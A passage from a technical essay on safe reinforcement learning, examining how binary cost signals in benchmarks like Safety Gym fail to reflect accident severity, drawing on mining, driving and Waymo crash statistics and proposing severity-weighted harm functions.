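where s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, and the probability refers to a step drawn at random from the character's experience. Dividing the limit by Z turns it into a rate between 0 and 1. A designer can then ask for "in lava at most 1% of the time" without knowing anything about the scale of the reward. Ubisoft gives the example of a 10% limit on jumping, which lets a character jump when it has to but not constantly.

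Choosing a limit is harder for a graded cost than for a binary one, because the designer has to know what totals are normal. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who had to train an unconstrained agent first to find out. Binary costs are also easy to reverse. For example, "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time".

In the main experiment, the character had five constraints. It could spend at most 1% of its time in lava, 1% above a speed limit, 1% low on energy, 10% looking away from the marker and 40% off the ground. It learned to meet each constraint on its own. With all five at once, it met them but never learned to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues then added a sixth constraint, reaching the goal in 99% of episodes, and let its multiplier also increase the weight of the ordinary reward. The character then met every constraint and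 reached the goal. The method also worked with four constraints in a much larger world, where the lava limit was 0.1%, although training took up to 50 million steps.

These results support limits over fixed penalties but do not show that indicators train better than graded costs, because the failed penalty searches also used indicators. Frequency is also what matters to a game designer, because unnecessary jumps are much alike, whereas collisions vary far more.

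Two members of the team later applied the idea to driving. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to plan paths on NAVSIM. They set a 1% limit each on at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. Each cost was 1 if the violation occurred anywhere in a scene, so the limits applied to the share of scenes with a violation, not the share of steps. On difficult real scenes, the share in which the car stayed in the drivable area rose from 78.9% to 92.8%, while the share without an at-fault collision barely changed, from 95.3% to 95.7%. Both remained below the 99% that the limits required.

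Even so, the constraints worked better than training directly on NAVSIM's score, which drops to 0 after any of these violations. Training on the score directly lowered the model's average score from 0.651 to 0.612, while the constrained version reached 0.774. Girgis and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that a zero score removes all other information about how well the car drove.

### Why a limit of zero still leaves violations

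A tolerance of 1% may suit a game character, but it is too high where a single violation could be disastrous. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tested whether agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian could meet a cost limit of zero in Safety Gym. The average episode cost fell to about 0.5 with a limit of 0.5, but neither method reached zero when the limit was 0, even after training had converged.

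Agents trained with a cost limit of zero still violate it, partly because the cost fluctuates around the limit during training. The cost can't go below zero, so every fluctuation is a violation. He et al. therefore tried negative limits. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but its reward fell sharply, because CPO ignores reward whenever the cost is over the limit, and the cost is always over a negative limit. Negative limits did not help PPO-Lagrangian.

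Sparse feedback is the explanation that He and colleagues emphasise. An indicator cost is 0 until the robot crosses a hazard's boundary, so passing just outside the hazard has the same cost as staying far away. Agents can still learn from this signal because their actions are partly random during training. An agent on a route close to a hazard sometimes enters it, which raises the route's average cost.

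Learning from binary costs gets harder as violations become rare. He et al. collected 30 episodes of 1,000 steps between updates. If a policy violates the constraint in one episode out of 50, about 55% of those batches contain no violation to learn from.

They then tried costs that respond before the boundary. If d_t is the distance to the nearest hazard at step t, one of these costs was

$$c_t = \max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\; 0)$$

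so every step towards the hazard had a cost equal to the distance covered. CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned little reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero with satisfactory reward. A second version had a cost of 1 for any step that did not take the robot farther away. It nearly or completely eliminated violations, at a heavy loss of reward for both methods. A third version also subtracted cost when the robot moved away, and it failed because negative costs made the limit of zero meaningless.

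### Searching for an additional cost

Since no hand-made cost worked well with both methods, He and colleagues automated the design. They kept the benchmark's own cost, c^ex, and added an intrinsic cost, c^in, computed by a very small neural network with 41 adjustable parameters θ. Its inputs were eight sensor readings about nearby hazards or pillars. The search can be written as

$$\min_\theta\; J_{c^{ex}}(\pi_\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; J_{c^{ex} + c^{in}_\theta}(\pi) \le 0$$

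with J_r as the expected reward. The agent trains on the combined cost, but the search judges the result by the benchmark's cost alone. It works as follows.

1. Create 50 random intrinsic cost functions.
2. Train one agent with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian on each of them.
3. Keep the 10% that led to the lowest average benchmark cost. If more than 10% led to zero, keep those with the highest reward.
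4. Make a new set of 50 by adding random noise to the survivors' parameters or rescaling them, and return to step 2.

Seven rounds, each with 50 candidates and two agents per candidate, took about 700 training runs and 54 hours on a computer with two graphics cards. No candidate in the first round led to zero violations, but more and more did in later rounds.

The search used only one task, in which the simple Point robot reaches goals among hazard zones. He and colleagues tested the best cost function on that task and five others, with five runs each. With the Point and Car robots, both training methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, reached zero violations with the added cost, and neither did without it. With Doggo, the four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, while CPO failed to learn the task with or without the added cost. The agents generally earned less reward with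 the added cost because they kept farther from obstacles.

A map of the intrinsic cost shows high values next to a hazard, so the search had more or less produced a safety margin. A hand-made margin also led to zero violations when set to three times, the largest size tested, but the agent earned much less reward. The combined cost never fell to zero during training, so the agent was always over its limit and always under pressure to reduce cost. CPO's negative limit had a similar effect, but the intrinsic cost also depends on where the robot is.

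### Why a flat cost does not favour milder violations

AutoCost deals with the lack of feedback before a violation. Another problem is that once the robot has crossed the boundary, the indicator has the same value however deep the robot goes or however hard it hits something.

Two routes through a hazard zone with a radius of 0.2 m each spend 10 steps inside. Route A clips the edge and never goes more than 1 cm in, while Route B goes straight through the centre. If each step inside has a cost of 1, both routes have a total cost of 10, so a Lagrangian method that penalises total cost gives them the same penalty.

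1. Every step inside has a cost of 1, so each route has a cost of 10.
2. The method multiplies cost by the Lagrange multiplier λ, so each route loses 10λ.
3. If the rewards are R_A and R_B, the difference between the routes is

$$(R_B - 10\lambda) - (R_A - 10\lambda) = R_B - R_A$$

4. Training makes the route with the higher reward more likely. Route B covers 40 cm in its 10 steps and route A only about 12 cm, so if reward depends on progress towards a goal, route B will usually win.

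Raising λ makes both routes less attractive than a detour around the zone, but it can't make route A better than route B. A cost based on depth could make A better, since the total cost would be about 0.07 for A and 1.0 for B.

The same reasoning applies to impacts. A robot that touches a pillar for a single step at 0.1 m/s incurs the same cost of 1 as a robot that does so at 1 m/s, and the faster one has probably made more progress. Braking before an unavoidable collision also uses up time without lowering the cost, unless it shortens the contact.

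The comparison holds only if both routes take the same time. If both robots moved at the same speed, the route through the centre would take about three times as long as the one that clips the edge, so an indicator would penalise it more. An agent at the centre also has more unsafe steps ahead than one near the edge, and its estimate of future cost can reflect that. Duration is therefore a rough substitute for depth in hazard zones. In collisions, however, longer contact is often less severe, as with the slow scrape and the full-speed collision compared earlier.

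Sparse feedback and flatness can occur separately, as the table shows.

| Cost | Is there a cost before the violation? | Does a worse violation cost more at equal duration? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Gym's default indicator | No | No |
| Depth inside a hazard zone | No | Yes |
| 1 for each step that does not take the robot farther from a hazard | Yes | No |
| Distance moved towards a hazard in each step | Yes | Not for impact speed |

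In the last row, approaching a pillar from a metre away adds up to a cost of 1, whether the robot moves slowly or quickly. An agent trained on this cost learns to keep its distance, but not to slow down.

AutoCost criticises indicator costs, but its appendix defines the hazard cost as the robot's depth inside the zone and makes only the pillar cost binary. If the appendix is accurate, both methods failed to reach zero violations even with a graded hazard cost. That fits the sparse-feedback explanation and suggests that grading the cost inside the boundary is not enough to keep an agent out.

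### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work confirms that very strict limits can backfire. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compares several methods on robot navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had the worst reward and safety with a limit of 2, but did much better with a limit of 25. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge even on simple tasks with a limit of 0.5, while CPO converged on two of them. On the easiest level of HASARD, however, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian kept to tighter limits too, though it earned less reward.

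*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) identifies one way sparse costs lead to violations. In its navigation tasks, the network that predicts future costs underestimated them early in training, so the agent exceeded its cost limit in both training and tests. According to the paper, this was a bigger obstacle than the way the agent explores. One remedy it suggests is to replay the most informative past experience more often.

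Feedback is even sparser in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), where each recorded episode stops at the first violation and has a single label, 1 if there was a violation and 0 if not. The method spreads this label over earlier steps to estimate which decisions led to the violation. This may help an agent avoid accidents, but the label is 1 whether the accident is mild or severe.

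Some training methods cannot use a binary cost. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two versions of a driving task called CarRun, one with a binary cost and one whose cost includes the distance to the walls. An older method, SafeHIRO, could train only on the second because it needs a cost that changes smoothly. The paper's own method stayed out of the danger zone with either cost.

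*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of binary and continuous safety margins. It trained models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The method estimates the worst safety margin that the robot will reach from its current position. If that estimate is comfortably safe, training improves the reward, and otherwise it improves safety. Only the type of margin differed between the two versions. The binary margin was +1 when the robot was safe and −5 in a collision. The continuous margin came from a vision-language model that rated each camera image for things like the distance to the nearest obstacle.

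| Environment | Success, binary | Success, continuous | Cost, binary | Cost, continuous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

Success is the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without any violation, and cost is the average per episode. The continuous margin clearly improved success in only two of the four environments, and the difference between 0.65 and 0.68 is within the normal variation between training runs. Tayal and Nambi's conclusion that the binary margin makes performance collapse in three environments therefore seems too strong. In the two environments with a clear improvement, the continuous margin also more than doubled the average cost, so the episodes with violations must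 have had longer or more frequent ones.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, because the continuous margin changes before a collision as well as during it. In the navigation tasks, none of the vision-language model's questions are about speed or force. A test of flatness would keep the cost at zero outside the boundary, vary it only inside, and measure how far inside the agents went or how fast they hit things.

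Richer signals don't always produce a clear result. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds such signals to PPO-Lagrangian in the FormulaOne task. The rate of what the paper calls catastrophes was 5.5 percentage points higher than with one version of plain PPO-Lagrangian and 10.3 points lower than with another. No agent completed the route, and cost depended strongly on how much an agent moved, so the paper treats the comparison as uninformative about safety.

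Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, explicitly object to flat costs. They trained a car to swerve around obstacles on slippery roads. The cost is 0 as long as a learned model predicts that the car can stay safe, then rises with the size of the predicted violation up to a maximum of 1. They argue that a binary cost would leave the agent unable to tell slight violations from severe ones. Their method reached the goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the alternatives they tested. Because the cost starts before contact, some of this improvement may come from earlier feedback. The cost is also flat once it reaches its maximum, and the reward includes a collision penalty that is the same at any speed.

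Benchmark designers have so far made some costs graded and left others binary. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues use costs that grow with depth inside a hazard region or with height above a threshold, but the cost of hitting a solid obstacle is still binary. That binary cost gives an agent no incentive to hit an obstacle more gently, unless a gentler impact also ends sooner.

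## What benchmark results show about avoiding catastrophes

An agent may hit obstacles gently even if it has no incentive to, perhaps because it has learned to move slowly. Most published results report only a total cost, so they seldom show whether the agent hits obstacles gently. Using that total to measure safety assumes, as Ray and colleagues write in defending the cost rate, that "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk".

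### Equal costs and unequal harm

Suppose that every unsafe step has a cost of 1 and that a step of kind k does an amount of harm w_k, its severity weight. If a policy averages N_k unsafe steps of kind k per episode, its cost C and its harm H are

$$C = \sum_k N_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad H = \sum_k w_k N_k$$

The harm per unsafe step, H/C, is an average of the weights, so it lies somewhere between the smallest weight and the largest. For two policies A and B with the same cost, this gives

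$$\frac{H_B}{H_A} \le \frac{w_{\max}}{w_{\min}}$$

If the worst kind of unsafe step does 1,000 times as much harm as the mildest, two policies, A and B, with identical costs can differ in harm by a factor of up to 1,000. The difference is largest when all of B's unsafe steps are of the worst kind and all of A's are of the mildest. This limit applies only if every harmful step has a cost. When hitting an object adds no cost, as with the vase in Goal1, the difference has no limit.

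A policy with a lower cost can still do more harm. In the example below, both policies meet the usual cost limit of 25, and a severe step has a weight of 1,000.

| Average per episode | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor unsafe steps | 24 | 19 |
| Severe unsafe steps | 0 | 1 |
| Episode cost | 24 | 20 |
| Harm | 24 | 1,019 |

B looks safer than A because its cost is lower, but it does about 42 times as much harm if a severe step counts for 1,000 minor ones. That weight is only an illustration, but B does more harm than A whenever a severe step counts for more than five minor ones.

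A severe accident in every episode would be hard to overlook, so a more realistic example makes such accidents rare. If B has one severe step in every 100 episodes, its average cost is 19.01 and its average harm is 19 + 10 = 29, which is still more than A's. B is less harmful than A only if severe steps occur in fewer than one episode in 200. A rate of one in 200 adds 0.005 to the average cost, a difference too small for any published comparison to detect.

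With a weight ratio of 1,000, cost alone guarantees that B is less harmful than A only if B's cost is less than a thousandth of A's, or 0.024 in this example. The costs of published methods differ by much less than a factor of 1,000.

The premise holds if both policies have the same mix of minor and severe unsafe steps, because H/C is then the same for both and harm is proportional to cost. In effect, Ray and colleagues assume that training changes how often unsafe steps happen but not how bad they are on average. That may be true in many cases, but testing it requires a record of severity, which an indicator cost doesn't provide.

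### Results on the 18 Safety Gym environments

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments with constraints. Two ignored cost. These were PPO and TRPO, a related algorithm that restricts how far each update can change the policy. The other three were CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. They ran each algorithm three times per environment, with different random seeds. Training took 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo.

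Costs and rewards differ a lot between tasks, so the researchers divided each result by the final result of unconstrained PPO on the same task before averaging. For the constraint, they compared only the cost above the limit:

$$\text{violation} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

J_c is the average episode cost at the end of training, and d is the cost limit, 25. The denominator has a tiny minimum value to avoid division by zero. A violation of 0 means the algorithm met the limit, and a violation of 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. "Return" is the total reward in an episode.

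| Algorithm | Violation | Cost rate | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.094 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% to 98% of the excess cost, but their return was two thirds to three quarters lower than PPO's. CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 41% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximations, and note that the result contradicts the paper that introduced the method. On the Doggo tasks, the return was 0.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.054 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Those agents stayed within or close to the cost limit largely because they had hardly learned the task.

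Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. Among agents that meet the limit after equally long training, one dominates another if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. With the allowance for noise in averages over many tasks, both Lagrangian methods meet the limit and rank above CPO. Neither dominates the other on the full set of environments, since TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate. On the recommended set of six environments, TRPO-Lagrangian does better on both measures, although its cost rate is only slightly lower (0.322 versus 0.323).

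The rule does not depend on severity. If policies A and B from the earlier example earned the same reward and had incurred the same costs throughout training, B would dominate A.

The results are good evidence that a Lagrangian method can keep the number of unsafe steps close to a chosen limit, even though the layout changes in every episode and an agent can't memorise a safe route. They are much weaker evidence about harm. PPO-Lagrangian had about a quarter of PPO's cost rate, so it would have caused more total harm in training than PPO if its average unsafe step had been more than about four times as harmful. Nothing suggests that this happened. Agents that earn so little reward may well move more slowly and hit things less hard, in which case harm fell by more than cost did. The published figures are compatible with either possibility. They also leave out contacts with the cost-free obstacles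 in six of the 18 environments.

More recent results have the same limitation. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues use a binary cost for speeding, leaving the permitted region and touching the ground with a restricted limb. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* includes velocity tasks, where only speeding adds cost. A fall is probably the most damaging event for a walking robot, but in these tasks it lowers the reward, by stopping a bonus for staying upright, rather than adding to the cost. A method that reduced speeding but increased falls would therefore get a better safety score.

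### How many episodes it takes to rule out a rare event

A benchmark could report the number of catastrophes separately, but none will usually occur in a short test, even when the policy is dangerous.

Suppose a catastrophe happens in each episode with probability p, independently of other episodes. The probability of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

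$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When an agent completes n episodes without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its catastrophe rate at about 3/n. After 100 such episodes, the true rate could still be about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% requires about 30,000 episodes without a catastrophe.

The rule applies to a fixed policy, and the policy changes with every update during training, so most of a training run doesn't count. For their PPO reference values, Ray and colleagues averaged return and cost over the last five epochs of training. If each epoch was one batch of data, that is 150 episodes per run for Point and Car. Even if no catastrophes occurred in those 150 episodes, the rule would only bound the catastrophe rate at 2%. One of the 2026 papers mentioned earlier used 10,000 test episodes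 per method, which would bound the rate at 0.03%, also with no catastrophes.

Comparing the catastrophe rates of two policies takes even more data than bounding the rate for one. If one policy averages one catastrophe per 1,000 episodes and the other averages one per 2,000, a researcher would need roughly 47,000 episodes of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

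Tests this long are practical in a simulator. Thirty thousand episodes of 1,000 steps come to 30 million steps, three times the length of a training run for the Point robot, but testing doesn't require updating the network. Such long tests are usually impractical for robots in the real world. A simulated test bounds the rate of catastrophes only in the simulator, which may lack the situations that cause them in practice. A long test in Safety Gym would not help much, since no event there counts as a catastrophe.

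The rarity of catastrophes affects learning as well as testing. Ray and colleagues observe that standard methods using neither stored experience nor a model of the environment have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. A Point agent trains for 10,000 episodes, so if its policy had a catastrophe in one episode out of 10,000, it would encounter about one during training. If its cost averaged the limit of 25 per episode, the catastrophic step would be one of about 250,000 unsafe steps, each with a cost of 1.

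### Do minor accidents predict severe ones?

If minor events reliably predicted severe ones, a benchmark could count the frequent events and leave out the rare ones. Safety researchers have argued for decades about whether minor events predict severe ones, first for factories and mines and then for roads.

The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied about 50,000 workplace incidents in the 1930s. He proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents without injury. People usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Later writers added the claim that minor and major accidents have similar causes, so a company can prevent deaths by dealing with small incidents.

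Critics dispute both the ratio and the inference. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio between editions of his book without explanation, and that his original files no longer exist. Manuele also argued that fatal accidents often occur without warning from minor ones. Some studies have found that minor and severe accidents have similar causes, while others have found different causes.

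Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, tested the idea on 27,446 mines in the United States. Using data from 2000 to 2012, they predicted whether anyone would die at a mine from the number of incidents there the year before. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The table shows the factor by which the odds of at least one death the next year rose with each additional incident, first for each type of incident alone and then after adjusting for the other types and the hours worked at the mine.

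| Type of incident in the previous year | Alone | Adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable incident without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Large mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths, because more people work there for longer. Without adjusting for this, every type of incident predicts deaths, which supports Heinrich. After adjustment, disabling injuries still have some predictive value, but the two less serious types of injury have almost none.

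Incidents without injury remain significant, which makes sense because the ones a mine has to report include explosions, fires, roof falls and failures of hoisting equipment, all of which could easily have killed someone. Per hour worked, mines that had a death the following year reported nearly seven times as many of these incidents as other mines, but only about twice as many injuries with lost days. Part of this gap may arise because some kinds of mine are more dangerous and also have more to report. A gravel pit, for example, has no roof that could fall. Still, the pattern suggests that an event without injury is a useful warning when it involves enough energy to kill. A Safety Gym cost of 1 for touching a pillar doesn't distinguish a contact with that much energy from a harmless one.

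### Near-crashes and crashes

Road researchers are also interested in frequent events, because a study of a hundred cars will record very few crashes. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from a study that fitted about 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. In a near-crash, somebody has to brake or swerve nearly as hard as the vehicle can to avoid a crash.

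They argued that near-crashes can stand in for crashes if the two have similar causes and their frequencies rise and fall together. The second condition held fairly well. For each additional near-crash a driver had, the expected number of crashes rose by a factor of 1.23. Combining near-crashes with crashes made estimates of risk factors more precise but always too low, so a factor that appears to raise risk in the combined data probably raises the risk of a crash by at least as much.

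The evidence that near-crashes and crashes have the same causes was weaker. Drivers reacted before 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues did not see this as a problem because, they argued, a driver's last-second response does not help create the danger.

Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, objects that failing to react is a major cause of crashes. In a national study of serious truck crashes, absent or faulty reactions made up 65% of the known driver errors. A definition based on evasive manoeuvres also tends to exclude sleeping drivers. Truck drivers had fallen asleep in one of 915 recorded critical events, compared with 3.8% of the serious crashes. Knipling also reanalysed data from Guo and colleagues and found that the triggers of crashes and near-crashes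 had a correlation of only 0.18. More than half of the crashes involved a single vehicle, compared with 8% of the near-crashes.

Even the crashes in that study were mostly minor. A crash meant any contact with a measurable transfer of energy, much like a contact in Safety Gym, and only five of the 69 crashes caused an injury. Severe crashes tend to be of different types. Among large trucks in the United States in 2012, 17.7% of fatal crashes were head-on collisions with a car that had crossed the centre of the road, compared with 0.2% of crashes that caused only property damage. Pedestrians or cyclists were involved in 9.1% of the fatal crashes and less than 0.1% of the property-damage crashes.

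Knipling's figures also suggest realistic severity weights. Crashes with injuries ranging from visible to fatal made up 11% of police-reported truck crashes but did 80% to 90% of the harm. On average, each therefore did roughly 30 to 70 times as much harm as a less serious crash. That is well above the weight of 5 at which the ranking of policies A and B reverses, and the weight for fatal crashes alone would be much higher.

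More recent work supports the use of near-crashes within limits. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), a report from a US road safety research centre, rated 2,000 near-crashes by severity and compared them with crashes and normal driving. It concludes that near-crashes are informative about events of moderate and high severity, but their validity for extreme crashes needs more research. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) found that roads in California and Virginia with more hard braking also have more police-reported crashes. The relationship was significant in both states, although the coefficient was about ten times as large in Virginia. Data on hard braking therefore helps to find dangerous roads, but the study did not separate crashes by severity, and it doesn't show that a driver who brakes hard less often will have fewer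 severe crashes.

Knipling accepts that a specific minor event can be a good proxy for a specific kind of crash, as hard braking is for rear-end collisions. The same seems true for benchmarks. If a robot damages pillars by cutting corners too closely, grazes and hard collisions probably have the same cause, and reducing one should reduce the other. But if the hard collisions happen because the robot fails to respond to a fast-moving object, it can learn to stop grazing pillars and still have just as many hard collisions.

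Unlike the people in the studies of mines and drivers, a constrained agent is trained directly to reduce the count being measured, which is the number of unsafe steps. It can lower that number in ways that leave severe events unchanged or make them more frequent, for instance by replacing long scrapes with short collisions. A ratio of unsafe steps to severe events that held before training may therefore not hold afterwards.

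### Real crashes, counted by severity

By contrast, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, counts crashes separately at several levels of severity and compares each rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
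| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The company also reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Together with the 95% difference, this implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

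These figures provide a direct check on the premise that the mix of minor and severe events stays the same. About 5.7% of human drivers' injury crashes involved a serious injury or death (58 of roughly 1,024), compared with about 1.6% of Waymo's (3 of roughly 183). Three crashes are too few for a precise percentage, but the mix clearly seems to have shifted toward less severe crashes. Counting only total injury crashes would therefore understate the improvement.

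The mix of crashes changed as well. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, from an expected 169 to 88. Rear-end collisions therefore make up about half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ (2026)* studies such differences in crash mix for all driverless-car operators that report to the US government. This approach works without the mileage figures that only some operators publish, but it can't show whether crashes became more or less frequent.

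A simple count of contacts would have been much less informative. Operators must report any contact that causes damage, however slight. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. An indicator cost would weight each of those contacts the same as a fatal crash. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) narrowed the main comparison to injuries and airbag deployments, because these measure safety more directly.

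The severity levels are cumulative, so a fatal crash also counts as a crash with an injury. Waymo explains that a category that counted serious injuries but not deaths could mislead, because a system that killed people instead of injuring them would look safe. A benchmark could mislead in the same way if it reported each severity level separately and omitted the highest one.

Deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison, even after 271.3 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet that had driven that far without a fatal crash could only rule out rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles. To get around this, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's driving software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the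 other driver. This kind of test measures how well a system handles known dangers, and needs far fewer runs than a test that waits for them to arise by chance, but it can't reveal new kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers don't have.

### The case for abstract benchmarks

It may seem unfair to compare Safety Gym with injury statistics. Ray and colleagues describe its environments as "inspired by (though not exact simulations of) practical safety issues" in robotics. Its gremlins are simulated objects that injure no one, so even a more precise cost for hitting one would be invented. On this view, a benchmark gives every algorithm the same constraint and measures how well each one meets it. An engineer who later builds a real robot can take the algorithm that did best and supply a real cost function, with severity weights if needed.

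This defence is sound for comparisons of algorithms. A Lagrangian method works the same way whatever the cost stands for, and the finding that CPO overshoots its limit on most of these tasks is useful to anyone who might use CPO. For this purpose, flaws in the cost signal matter less than they would in a safety test of a finished product.

OpenAI presented Safety Gym as a way to compare how well algorithms "avoid costly mistakes while learning". Ray and colleagues, who built the suite, motivate their work with the "unacceptable catastrophes" that real-world exploration could cause. Their examples include injuries to people and damage to critical infrastructure by systems that manage power grids. Readers could reasonably expect a good score to be evidence of an algorithm's ability to avoid such events.

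The defence also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an algorithm that handles frequent, small costs will handle rare, large ones equally well. For example, a policy could have an average episode cost of 5 in each of two tasks. In the first, the robot takes about five unsafe steps per episode, each with a cost of 1. In the second, one episode in 200 contains a single catastrophe with a cost of 1,000. If the algorithm collects 30 episodes between updates, as in the Point and Car experiments, most updates in the second task will use data that contains no catastrophe.

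In the first task, the average cost of a batch will usually be between 4 and 6, so the Lagrange multiplier responds to a fairly accurate estimate. In the second task, about 86% of batches contain no catastrophe and have an average cost of 0, so the policy looks perfectly safe. The other 14% average at least 33, which is above the usual limit of 25, even though the true average is 5. The multiplier would therefore fall most of the time and jump after a single catastrophic episode. An algorithm that ranks first in the first task could do badly in the second, and the standard Safety Gym results do not include a test of this.

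## Ways to make the cost or the constraint reflect severity

A benchmark that tested for rare catastrophes would first need to distinguish them from minor collisions. Its designer could change the cost so that worse events add more. The designer could also keep the cost simple and change the constraint, either by setting a separate limit for each class of harm, limiting the worst episodes instead of the average, or requiring safety at every step.

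### Severity weights and harm functions

The smallest change is to multiply the cost of each kind of event by a severity weight. The simulator then only has to report what the agent hit. Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations*, show what this adds in a grid of 60 squares, one or two of which are failure states. Their Hazard Indicator is the total probability of reaching a failure state within three steps. Their Risk Indicator weights each probability by the cost of that failure:

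$$R(s) = \sum_k c_k\, h_k(s)$$

Here h_k(s) is the probability of reaching failure state k from state s, and c_k is the cost of that failure state. They consider the first indicator informative when all failures cost the same, but say that including the costs is crucial when the costs differ.

A weight for each type of event cannot separate a nudge from a full-speed crash. That takes a harm function, which estimates injury from physical quantities. For cars, the usual input is Δv, the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision. When road users A and B collide, A's change in speed is roughly

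$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v_{\text{rel}}$$

where m is mass and v_rel is the speed of one relative to the other at impact, which depends on both speeds and on the angle between their directions of travel. A common approximation for the risk of death, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) attributes to a researcher named Joksch, is

$$P = \min\left\{1,\; \left(\frac{\Delta v}{31.74\ \text{m/s}}\right)^4\right\}$$

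*Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) used this formula to measure accident severity. If a car hits a stationary car of the same mass at 50 km/h, each changes speed by 25 km/h, and the formula gives a risk of about 1 in 440. At an impact speed of 5 km/h, the risk is 10,000 times lower, but an indicator cost would be 1 in both cases.

The simulator has to supply the masses, speeds and directions of both parties, and usually the type of impact. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) reproduces separate official injury curves for frontal and rear-end collisions, each giving the probability of an injury at or above a certain level. Above a Δv of 85 km/h, the curve for any injury is too low to be consistent with the curves for severe injuries.

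Modeling a rear-end collision requires both sets of curves, one for the occupants of each car. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) splits the crash speed between the two cars according to their masses and combines their risks. If g_A and g_B are the probabilities of a given injury in each car, and the injuries are independent, the probability of at least one such injury is 1 − (1 − g_A)(1 − g_B).

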